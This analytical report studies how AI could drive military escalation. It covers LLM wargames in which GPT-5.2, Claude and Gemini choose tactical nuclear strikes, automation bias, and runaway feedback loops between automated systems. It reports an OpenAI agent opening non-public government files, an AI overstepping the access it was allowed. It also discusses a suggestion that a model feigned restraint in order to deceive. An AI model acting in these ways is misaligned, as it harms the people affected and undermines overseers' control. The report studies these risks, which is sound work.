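The models most clearly overestimated escalation when predicting whether Iran would withdraw from its commitments not to acquire nuclear weapons. After an attack damaged the nuclear facility at Natanz, they put the probability of withdrawal at 82% on average. Gemini's estimate was 95%, on the reasoning that a government fighting for survival would see the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a liability. Iran had not withdrawn when the researchers stopped checking in March. Gemini also gave a 65% chance that Britain would become directly involved, apparently because it gave too much weight to opposition politicians' demands for involvement. Claude's estimate, which took into account that Britain had no warships in the Gulf, was 18%.

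The treaty result is less damning than it looks because the question set no time limit and the researchers checked the outcome after as little as a week. A model that expected Iran to withdraw within a year would have scored badly even if it was right. Claude wrote that Iran was unlikely to leave the treaty formally in the near term, but its recorded probability was 66%. Claude may have understood "commitments" to include less formal steps.

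On average, the models put the chance of nuclear weapons being used at only 9%, and they predicted that Iran would target military bases rather than bomb indiscriminately, despite its leaders' threats. So the study does not show that models always overestimate how aggressive adversaries are. It covers one war, and each model answered each question once. The models were also outside observers, whereas a model advising one of the governments would have secret intelligence and face an adversary trying to mislead it.

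### Who is reading whom

When people lead both sides, they can misread each other in all the ways Jervis described, but each knows from experience what fear and pride can make a leader do. A person facing a delegated system has less basis for interpreting its actions. If an armed drone turns back from a disputed border, the other side may think the government that sent it has decided to back down, when the drone was only low on fuel. The other side may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a deliberate warning as a software fault.

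*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), tested whether it matters how much people know about a rival's AI. CSIS ran two games in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led a fictional nuclear power, Green, in a crisis with another, Purple, over a small ally of Green's. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups. One group's intelligence briefing described how far Purple had built AI into its national security system, while the other group knew only that Purple had some AI. Purple's moves followed a script that escalated over three rounds, whatever the players did.

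Not knowing about Purple's AI didn't significantly change how harshly players responded in the first round, or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation later. It made a significant difference only in the third round, after Purple had carried out large conventional strikes. Players who knew about the AI replied with limited strikes, while those who didn't know chose a harder conventional response, hoping that a show of strength would make up for what they didn't understand and end the fighting.

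This evidence is only suggestive. CSIS compared the groups on at least six outcomes. If the briefing had no effect and the tests were independent, six tests would have a 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26% chance of producing at least one significant result. Players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so one persuasive person could have changed several choices. But the result suggests a way for ignorance to cause escalation even if nobody thinks AI is dangerous in itself. In the first round, the group that didn't know also seemed to prefer moderately forceful steps that would test Purple's abilities and resolve. CSIS warns that testing a rival to reduce uncertainty could cause inadvertent escalation, since the rival may not see it as a test.

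The players also wanted to send more reconnaissance aircraft and other sensors to the region, but feared that Purple's automated warning systems would interpret this as preparing for an attack. CSIS thinks a system trained on past data would be more likely to make the opposite mistake. States often increase reconnaissance but rarely go to war, so the system would probably treat the extra flights as routine.

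That is true of a system that estimates how likely an attack is, but a warning system also has to decide when to sound an alarm. Suppose that one surge in reconnaissance in 500 comes before an attack, and that the system flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. The chance that a flagged surge means an attack is

0.002 × 0.9 / (0.002 × 0.9 + 0.998 × 0.05) = 3.5%

More than 96% of the alarms are false, even though the system is quite accurate. Its designers might accept that because missing a real attack would be far worse. The system becomes dangerous if officials hear "attack warning" and think an attack is likely, or if the alarm triggers a response automatically.

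If AI systems interpret intentions on both sides, they may understand each other well as long as they are similar. Projection worked badly for GPT-5.2 against Claude, but it would work well against an exact copy. However, similar systems can also make the same mistakes.

Fighting can make these misreadings worse. Some of the CSIS players worried that an attack on Purple's communications would leave the software advising its leaders with old information, so that it gave even worse advice. Others wanted to confuse that software to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. Purple could easily have read such interference as the first stage of an attack on its nuclear forces.

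### Deception and a thicker fog

CSIS argues that people who warn about AI and escalation overlook AI's main benefit. If software helps a government make sense of more information, it should misread its adversary less often. The game did not test this, because it varied what players knew about Purple's AI, not how well their own AI informed them.

Edward Geist, who studies nuclear strategy, expects AI to help whoever is hiding as well as whoever is looking. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) summarises his argument that AI could improve military deception and become a "fog of war machine". Geist sees an advantage in this, because a surprise attack on a country's nuclear forces makes sense only if the attacker can find nearly all of them. If a country has 20 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one,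 it has a 36% chance of finding them all. If decoys and false data cut the chance for each launcher to 80%, the chance of finding all 20 falls to about 1%, and both sides can worry less about a first strike.

But the same techniques can hide a state's intentions as well as its missiles. Suppose state A thinks there is a 5% chance that state B will attack this month. B's bombers leave their usual bases before 80% of attacks, and in 10% of months without one. If A sees them leave, its estimate rises to 30%, and if it sees them stay, its estimate falls to 1.2%. Now suppose that fake movements and fake bombers make A equally likely to see an apparent departure whether or not B plans to attack. A's estimate then stays at 5% whatever it sees. A loses both the warning of seeing the bombers leave and the reassurance of seeing them at home, so B will find it harder to calm A down if it wants to.

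Whether Geist's fog makes war less likely therefore depends on what the two sides can't see. Uncertainty about where the other side's missiles are discourages a first strike, but uncertainty about whether it is about to attack may encourage one, particularly if A thinks it would lose badly by waiting. Governments could try to keep missile positions secret while making it easy to check that bombers are still on the ground, but software that makes convincing fakes can obscure both.

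Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, takes a position between the two. She argues that better intelligence would help deterrence, but only if the algorithms are reliable and their data isn't badly biased. She also points out that AI is inherently opaque, partly because companies keep their models and training data secret. An adversary may therefore be unable to judge what an AI system is for, even when nobody is trying to deceive it.

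### Acts that nobody ordered

In both of Jervis's models, someone intended the adversary's action, out of ambition or fear. An AI agent can take an action that its principal never intended. SBS News reported in September 2026, and The Straits Times in October, that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on an Australian government portal that year and that the government heard about it only months later.

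Australia and the United States are allies, so neither was likely to treat this as an act of war. Between rivals in a crisis, the same event could look like espionage or preparation for an attack. The intruder would be foreign software from a company that might also work for its government. Lonergan notes that private firms develop most of the new AI with military uses, and that their interests can differ from those of their governments. A rival might not believe that such a firm had acted without its government's involvement, or that its software had acted without human direction.

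The agent's behavior would give investigators some clues. A stray agent may open files with no military value, or stop once it has finished an unrelated task. But a spy can also open useless files to hide what it is looking for, and a stray agent may open something sensitive by chance. Records of the agent's instructions would be better evidence, but the owner holds them and could have altered them. A hostile group could also take over a company's agent or imitate one, much like the third party in Johnson's example that attacks under a false flag.

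Prompt disclosure would help victims judge intent if owners did it routinely. Suppose that 60% of intrusions traced to a rival's AI agents are unintended and the rest are deliberate. Owners report 80% of the unintended ones within a day, while governments behind deliberate intrusions falsely report them as unintended only 5% of the time, because they want to avoid scrutiny. A report within a day then raises the probability that the intrusion was unintended from 60% to 96%, and silence lowers it to 24%. If owners normally take months to report anything, silence in the first few days is almost no evidence of intent, and the victim has to choose its response while the probability is still about 60%.

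Quick reports would also become less convincing if governments learned to use them as cover for deliberate intrusions. An owner could make its account more credible by shutting down the agent and letting the victim's investigators examine the agent's records, because a government behind a deliberate intrusion would have more to lose from this than an embarrassed company would. But rivals may be unwilling to open their systems to each other during a crisis.

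The right response to an unintended act also differs from what either of Jervis's models recommends. Threatening the agent achieves nothing, and reassuring its government doesn't make the agent safer. The victim needs the owner to find the fault and prevent another incident. The victim might threaten consequences if the owner doesn't, but retaliating as if the government had ordered the intrusion could start the spiral that both sides wanted to avoid.

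## Deadlines and shortened decision time

The victim of an intrusion by a stray AI agent may need days to learn whether anyone ordered the intrusion, while its leaders feel they have only hours to respond. Leaders are more likely to misjudge what happened when they have too little time to examine the evidence. Time pressure can also mean that a deadline will make a loss final, as when an ultimatum expires. Such a deadline changes what the options are worth, so it can lead to a dangerous choice even if the decision-maker has plenty of time to think and judges everything correctly.

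A model that can read a thousand reports in a minute may handle a shortage of time better than a person. But if its goal is to win, it has the same reason as a person to take risks before a deadline.

### Why the losing side gambles

An ice hockey team that is one goal behind in the last minute usually replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. This makes it more likely to concede another goal, but losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. Earlier in the match, the team keeps its goalkeeper because it still has time to equalise without that risk.

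Say that A is losing a crisis. Defeat is worth 0 to it, victory 1 and disaster −5. A drastic escalation would give A a 50% chance of winning and a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise A would lose anyway. On average, escalating is worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5) = 0.25

Early in the crisis, A might still have a 30% chance of recovering by ordinary means, so waiting is worth 0.3 and A holds back. On the last day that chance is gone, so waiting is worth 0 and A escalates, even though its values and its estimates of the risks have not changed. If disaster were worth −15, escalating would be worth −0.25 and A would accept defeat even on the last day.

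If B is ahead, it can anticipate A's gamble. It could offer a settlement worth more than 0.25 to A, which would make the gamble pointless. It could also attack early to remove A's last chance, so a deadline can cause escalation well before it arrives.

### Games with and without deadlines

In 12 of the 21 games in Payne's nuclear tournament, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. In the other nine, the scenario set none. The records below exclude games in which a model played itself, and the averages use Payne's escalation scale.

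| | Wins–losses without a deadline | Wins–losses with one | Average action without | Average action with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat against cities and a final nuclear warning). Claude's behaviour hardly changed, with a typical peak of about 850 in both kinds of game, but it went from three wins over GPT-5.2 to three losses.

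The change in GPT-5.2's escalation is better supported than the change in its results. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, all of them games with deadlines. If those wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, all six would have been in deadline games about 3% of the time. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in one of six seats without a deadline and in all eight with one, a split that would arise by chance about once in 330 tries if the seats were independent. The deadline games were also shorter, averaging 11 turns instead of 22, so GPT-5.2 escalated further despite having fewer turns in which to do so.

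Some of GPT-5.2's choices resemble the hockey team's. On the last turn of a 15-turn contest for mineral rights, it was behind, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. A single large escalation late in a game could also explain much of the rise in its average. For example, in an 11-turn game, ten actions at 78 and a final one at 900 would average 153.

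In another game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then chose several tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19 of 20. Payne suggests that the model exploited its reputation for restraint. But its announcement on that turn matched the action it chose, and the approaching deadline can explain the strikes even if the model had no plan to deceive.

Other choices don't look like last-move gambles. Half of the deadline games ended more than two turns early. Gemini launched an all-out attack on turn 4 of one game, and GPT-5.2 issued its final nuclear warning on turn 5 of another, although both games had a limit of 15 turns. In the scenario used for both games, the models were warned that hesitation meant annihilation, which is a more likely reason for these moves than the deadline.

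The games without a scenario deadline weren't completely open-ended, because the models knew that play would stop after 40 turns. On turn 40 of one of these games, Claude described its position as catastrophic. It announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward, but threatened the opponent's cities instead, and won. Claude appears to have taken a last-move gamble in a game that Payne counts as open-ended, even though its behaviour seemed the least affected by deadlines of any model's.

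Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of their scenarios, which also threatened players with nuclear attack or the overthrow of their government. He mentions earlier games in which GPT-5.2 de-escalated in the nuclear-attack scenario when the program did not enforce the deadline. Those games would be a much better comparison, but he gives no figures for them, and his list of open-ended scenarios does not include the nuclear-attack scenario.

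The rules also make a late gamble less risky than it would be in reality. When a game stops at the deadline, the opponent has no turn left to retaliate. A government that used nuclear weapons an hour before an ultimatum expired would still face the other side's missiles after the deadline.

Researchers could isolate the effect of a deadline without playing whole games. They could save one position from turn 15 in which a model is slightly behind, then present it a hundred times in each of several versions that change the deadline but keep the same story and opponent.

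| Version of the position | What the incentive to gamble predicts |
|---|---|
| The game ends after this turn | Frequent extreme escalation |
| The game continues to turn 40 | Much less |
| Scoring ends after this turn, but the opponent can still retaliate | Less, if the model gives weight to retaliation |
| The game ends after this turn, but the model is ahead | Little, unless it expects the opponent to gamble |

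If the model escalated equally often in all four versions, the story would be a better explanation than the deadline.

### A turn limit does not make a model hurry

Payne's rules did not reduce a model's computing time between its first turn and its last. The results therefore show how models respond to an approaching loss, but not how they decide when they have less time to compute.

A closer equivalent of human haste is a smaller reasoning budget, which limits how much working a model can produce before it answers. Researchers could vary that budget in the saved position while keeping the deadline fixed. More reasoning would not necessarily make a model more careful, because it could help the model notice a risk but could also produce more arguments for taking it. GPT-5.2 wrote that the framing and time pressure might be "biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations", but six turns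 later it still chose the tactical strikes.

Computing time is only part of the time a decision takes. If a second radar cannot confirm a missile launch for another eight minutes, a faster model will not shorten that wait.

### Petrov's false alarm

In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system indicated that American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors it was a malfunction, not an attack (Horowitz, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). He was right, and nuclear war could easily have followed if he had trusted the system.

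Petrov had very little time, but he could compare what the system showed with what he knew about nuclear strategy. He later explained that it showed only five missiles, whereas he expected a real first strike to involve many more. He also doubted the system, which was new.

That detail could change an estimate a great deal. Imagine that the alarm alone had made an attack seem as likely as not. If only 1% of real first strikes would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few, the chance of a real attack falls to

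0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2%

If a system had reported only a 50% chance of attack, without the number of missiles, an officer in Petrov's position would have had less reason to doubt the warning. An AI warning system could make this problem worse by combining hundreds of signals into one score. As Horowitz notes, it would also have to learn largely from simulated attacks, because there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to train it on. Its operators would need some way to recognise a situation that the simulations had missed.

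### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject good advice because it comes from software, and either error can be deadly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile systems misidentified aircraft and three people died. The crews were used to relying on the automated settings. Kahn here is Lauren Kahn, a researcher on military technology, not Herman Kahn, the strategist who devised the escalation ladder.

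Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most knowledge and experience. A short introduction to AI could therefore leave officials more prone to over-reliance than no introduction, although the survey compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned.

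Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all trials, including those with correct advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% and the comparison group in 9.0%. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between participants.

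Military education may explain the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but so could timing or skill. The public took the survey in 2022, before many people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets also answered 77% of the practice questions correctly, while the public managed 52%, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill is less likely to explain all of it.

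Neither group trusted software much more than people. The cadets changed their answers about equally often after advice from an AI system and from a human analyst. How well the adviser had been tested made more difference. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being developed. Some apparent automation bias may be ordinary willingness to take advice.

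Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably exaggerates the groups' distrust. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But their analysis of the public covers 1,592 trials, which is about the total number that would have included AI advice (702 people doing five easy trials each, with advice in about 45% of them, would produce roughly 1,580). The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the first answer, and people who kept their answer in those trials were not rejecting the advice.

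Algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a computer even when it is right, is still a danger. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement. Teaching officers to doubt the computer, as Stanislav Petrov did when he dismissed a false missile warning in 1983, would not have helped on the Vincennes.

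A student's survey experiment put 113 people in a position closer to Petrov's. In each of five imaginary crises with North Korea, they had one minute and 45 seconds to study 25 warning signs, then decided whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. In the last crisis the signs looked fairly harmless, but an AI adviser told two of the three groups that the chance of a North Korean launch was 67% and recommended striking first. Among people whose adviser had performed well in the first four crises, 31% launched. The rate was 9% among people whose adviser had already raised one clearly unreasonable alarm, the same as among people with no adviser.

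The percentages correspond to 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44, so the rates are uncertain, and most participants had no relevant expertise. The experiment also had no group with a human adviser, who might have been just as persuasive. But the result suggests that a good record can lead people to trust a system too much. A warning system that correctly reports no attack every day for ten years gives its operators far more reason to trust it than four practice rounds gave the participants, without showing how it would perform in a crisis. Operators might stay more alert if their training included simulated failures.

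Adding a second AI system as an adviser may not help either. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 faced the same crises ten times in each condition. In the last crisis, neither model launched without an adviser, but after reading advice from one with a good record, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are old, but newer ones could make the same mistake if they read each other's conclusions instead of examining the evidence separately.

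These experiments used time limits but did not compare rushed people with unhurried ones, so they cannot show how much haste adds to automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn did not set out to test the effect of time limits, which they consider well established by earlier research. A direct test would give everyone the same false alarm and the same advice, but allow some people two minutes to decide and others twenty.

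### Whether AI saves time

Horowitz argues that faster detection of a missile launch could give leaders more time to think before they respond. AI is likely to speed up parts of military work. According to Kahn and colleagues, the American Maven Smart System, which combines data to find targets, let a 20-person army unit match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff.

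AI could also slow decisions in a crisis, according to *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024). It describes an exercise in which experts worked through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan and were offered an AI assistant that proposed military actions and explained the likely consequences. The experts first wanted to know how the system worked and why it made its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with advice from the people in the room. Rivals' use of AI could cause further delay. In one part of the scenario, a fake video showed Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president, and officials would have had to establish whether it was real while the public demanded action.

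This was a discussion among experts, not a timed experiment, and officials who used the same assistant every day might have fewer questions. But it identifies a delay that estimates of processing speed leave out, which is the time officials spend checking the software's conclusion. If missiles will land in 25 minutes and analysts need 10 minutes to interpret the warning, the president has 15 minutes to decide. If software interprets the warning in one minute, the president has 24. But if officials then spend 12 minutes checking its conclusion, the president has 12, three fewer than without the software.

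AI therefore saves the most time when nobody checks its output, which is also when automation bias does the most damage. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that the pressure to agree could be especially strong in a hurried group. One of their experts compared using the AI to having Henry Kissinger at the table. But they also say that an assistant that proposes neglected options could break up a premature consensus. Considering those options would take time, but it might be worth the delay.

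It might be better for software to find and arrange the evidence and for people to judge it. In Petrov's case, the display would have shown the number of missiles and whether another sensor had confirmed them before it showed any estimate of the chance of attack. Officials could test such a display in exercises by measuring how long they take to decide and how often they catch a false alarm.

Even if AI saves time, a government might not use it to deliberate. Kahn and colleagues describe how Maven's speed helped American forces attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short period. When one side targets faster, the other also has less time to respond. If both sides keep speeding up to stay ahead, neither gains time to think, and their automated systems may begin reacting directly to each other.

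### Who has reason to automate

Most governments want to keep control of their nuclear weapons, so they need a strong reason to let a machine decide when to use them. Horowitz argues that a state has less reason to do so if it is confident it could retaliate after being attacked. Such a state can wait and check whether an alarm is real. A state that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in a first strike may feel it has to respond before it knows whether the alarm is real.

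Let a be the chance that an attack is coming in a given crisis, and s the chance that the state could still retaliate if it waited for people to decide. An automated system would guarantee retaliation but has a chance f of launching by mistake. If losing the ability to retaliate would be as bad as an accidental launch, automation is worthwhile when

a(1 − s) > f

Suppose the chance of an attack is 2%. A state with a 95% chance of still being able to retaliate without automation should accept automation only if the chance of it causing an accidental launch is below 0.1%. If the state's chance of being able to retaliate were 30%, it could accept a risk of up to 1.4%. These limits assume that an accidental launch is as bad as losing the ability to retaliate. If it is ten times as bad, both limits fall by a factor of ten. Verifying even the 0.1% limit with 95% confidence would take about 3,000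 realistic trials without a failure.

Horowitz considers the evidence too limited to settle the question, but some cases fit his argument. The United States, which has a secure submarine force, declared in 2022 that people would remain involved in all decisions to use nuclear weapons. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. Russia fits less well, because it has a large nuclear force yet has discussed uncrewed bombers and a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's weaker conventional forces, which might make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

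The Soviet Perimeter system suggests that a state with plenty of missiles may still have a low s if it doubts that its leaders or command system would survive. A secure state might also automate to make a threat more believable, and being confident that it could retaliate would not remove that motive.

AI could tempt a state to automate its response to an attack, and could also make it less confident that its weapons would survive one. Drones might track mobile missile launchers, and sensors in narrow sea passages might detect submarines. Horowitz doubts that such searches will work well enough for a reliable first strike, since launchers move after a drone has found them and submarines are hard to follow underwater. But a government that fears losing its weapons has much the same incentive to automate as one that really could lose them. A state that uses AI to hunt for a rival's missiles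 therefore gives the rival a reason to automate its response, and would probably be the target if a false alarm triggered that response.

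## Automated responses that amplify each other

When two automated systems respond directly to each other, a crisis can grow even if both work as designed, each follows a rule that looks sensible by itself, and neither owner wants a war. Whether the crisis grows depends on how strongly each system responds to the other.

Suppose A's system answers every hostile act by B with one that is g times as intense, and B's system does the same to A. If the first act has an intensity of 1, the intensity after n responses is

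gⁿ

With g = 0.8, the tenth response has an intensity of about 0.11, and the exchange fades. With g = 1.2, the intensity passes 100 at the 26th response. That takes 26 days if the systems respond once a day, and 2.6 seconds if they respond ten times a second.

An exchange grows if g is above 1 and dies out if g is below 1, regardless of how fast the responses come. Faster responses leave less time to stop an exchange that is growing. If officials need two days to notice the problem and intervene, an exchange with g = 1.2 and one response a day reaches an intensity of 1.44 by then. With one response an hour, it reaches more than 6,000.

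A government might choose a g above 1 on purpose, so that attacking it is never worthwhile, or it could end up with one by mistake. If both systems are set to match the other side's last act exactly, but their sensors overstate every act by 20%, g is 1.2. Each owner could then show from its records that its own system had only answered in kind, making this an automated version of the spiral Jervis described.

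The two sides need not respond equally strongly. If A answers with a times B's last act and B with b times A's, each full round multiplies the intensity by ab. The exchange therefore grows whenever ab is greater than 1, even if A always does less than B has just done. Starting small delays escalation but doesn't prevent it. With g = 1.2, if the first act is a tenth as intense, the exchange reaches an intensity of 100 at the 38th response instead of the 26th.

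### Two sellers and a book about flies

In April 2011, Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, watched two pricing programs drive up each other's prices. Eisen writes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that a researcher in his laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. The next day, both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

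Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so both prices rose by roughly 27% a day. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook's price at $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at these multipliers would bring it to within $50 of its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

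Both rules made commercial sense. Profnath wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own a copy and planned to buy one elsewhere if an order came in, so it needed a price high enough to cover that purchase. Bordeebook also had far more positive feedback than most sellers and could hope that some buyers would pay extra for a seller they trusted. But neither program had an upper limit or accounted for the used copies at $35.54.

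The case also shows that a runaway exchange can be slow. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. If bordeebook's price had started near that level and risen at the same rate throughout, it would have taken about 51 days to reach the peak. The sellers had weeks to step in, but apparently nobody was checking the prices.

Profnath could have stopped the rise on its own, but only by pricing its copy below 79% of bordeebook's. A state in the same position would have to answer each attack with a much weaker one, and its adversary might take that as permission to continue. Reversing the rise was also easier than de-escalating a conflict would be, because bordeebook's program used only profnath's latest price, so one correction brought both prices down. A government that has lost ships still takes those losses into account after the other side stops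 firing.

Eisen and his colleagues soon began to think about how someone could exploit such predictable rules, and he expected stranger results with more than two sellers. Adding a third participant can indeed make an exchange escalate. Suppose three states have systems that each respond with 0.6 times the combined hostility of the other two. An exchange between any two of them would die out. When all three are involved, each faces twice as much hostility, so the intensity grows by a factor of 1.2 with each round of responses. Engineers who tested the systems only in pairs would conclude that they were safe.

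### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down by more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly, according to a joint report by staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the American regulators of securities and futures markets. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report's account and analyses every trade in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

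At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within seconds and rarely holds large positions, bought some of the first contracts. Other firms bought E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the selling to the stock market.

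The high-frequency traders could absorb very little of this. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts. Together they had handled about a third of trading over the previous three days but never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Instead, they passed contracts back and forth. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded 27,000 contracts at one point while changing their combined holdings by only about 200.

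Those resales counted as trading volume, so they made the fund's program sell faster. If each contract the program sold changed hands m times within the minute, including the original sale, it added m to the volume and 0.09m to the program's target for the next minute. The loop's multiplier is therefore 0.09m, which exceeds 1 only if m is above about 11. If m was 5, the multiplier was 0.45, and each contract sold would have led to the sale of about 0.8 more over the following minutes, a large effect but not a runaway one. This simplified calculation suggests that the 9% rule made the selling worse but would not have produced a crash on its own.

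One of those causes was a shortage of buyers. By 2:45:28 the standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen below 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. Shortly before, the high-frequency traders had quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell sharply as they did.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard is designed for cases where a cascade of orders would move the price more than six index points. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through. The exchange reopened with an auction, and prices stabilised. The fund's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back at its earlier level.

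The disruption in individual shares lasted longer. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. These orders reached a market with few buyers and pushed prices down further. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those securities' 2:40 prices.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not significantly change how they traded while the price was falling, but slower intermediaries did. In a 2014 version of the paper, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of everyone else. The same behaviour had done no obvious harm on the three days before the crash, so a test on those days would not have revealed the danger. This seems to be the most relevant part of the case for military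 systems, which engineers also test mainly in ordinary conditions.

The flash crash is otherwise less clear evidence of amplification than the price of Eisen's book. Someone at the fund decided to sell, and other large investors were selling too. FOW reports that between 2:32 and 2:45 such investors sold about 80,000 contracts net, 13 times the usual level, while those on the other side bought about 50,000, 10 times the usual level. Any market, automated or not, would have had difficulty with such an imbalance.

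It is also hard to know how much the pause helped. The timing suggests that it did, but prices might have recovered soon anyway. Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate anything, though it may have been long enough for buy orders to accumulate. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might not be enough after a major news event. Regulators wanted longer pauses for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the SEC approved rules that June requiring exchanges to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

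### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, asks whether opposing military systems could cause a "flash war". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that competition may force a military to speed up to keep pace with a rival whose machines make faster but worse decisions, even if its officers would rather not. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for human control a "battlefield singularity". Past that point, people could change the general instructions but not intervene in the fighting as it happened.

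Scharre expects this to take several decades, if it happens at all. He wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent to the safeguard in financial markets, where regulators can halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast.

Another reason Scharre wants people involved is that soldiers can usually work out what a commander means by an order to defend themselves without starting a war. In the model, such soldiers don't have a fixed g. They might answer a minor provocation in kind but hold back as the next step gets closer to war. A rule that always responds 20% harder would not hold back. Scharre accepts that AI systems may come to understand orders like this, but he would not rely on it.

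Language models don't seem to have a fixed g either. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in Payne's nuclear tournament, but that restraint largely disappeared when the scenario set a deadline. Payne's scale ranks actions without measuring how much worse one is than another, so it can't be used to calculate g. Still, an exchange between the same two models might die out in one scenario and grow in another.

Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019) examines two features of autonomous weapons: faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices. GovAI, a research centre, lists both in its summary of his talk of the same name. In remarks that the Nuclear Threat Initiative summarised in *Risky Business*, he noted that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory. His later article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains why this matters for nuclear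 weapons. A government that fears losing a conventional war too quickly to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear forces might plan to launch on warning, or authorise officers in advance to launch without further orders.

This danger can arise if governments merely believe that a war would be very fast. Their preparations could make a crisis less stable years before automated systems first escalate against each other in a flash war, or even if that never happens. The RAND wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation is closer to Scharre's concern.

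### Where war resembles a market

| | What allows a fast exchange | What limits it | Whether the damage can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | Programs trade within milliseconds | The exchange can stop everyone at once | Often, since prices recover and exchanges can cancel trades |
| Cyber operations | Software can react immediately | Most attacks need access that takes time to obtain | Partly, by restoring systems from backups |
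| Air and missile defence | Missiles arrive within seconds or minutes | The supply of interceptors | Not if the system shoots down a crewed aircraft |
| Drone fleets | Nearby drones can fire on each other within seconds | Flight time, batteries and ammunition | No |

Cyber operations look most like trading, because the whole exchange can take place in software. But much automated defence ends the exchange by blocking a suspicious connection or isolating an infected computer. The exchange can escalate only if the defence strikes back at the attacker's network, and even then each side can immediately use only the access it already has. After that, it has to find new weaknesses. An automated counterattack may also hit the wrong country, because attackers often work through other people's computers. This could bring in a third party like the one in the example above.

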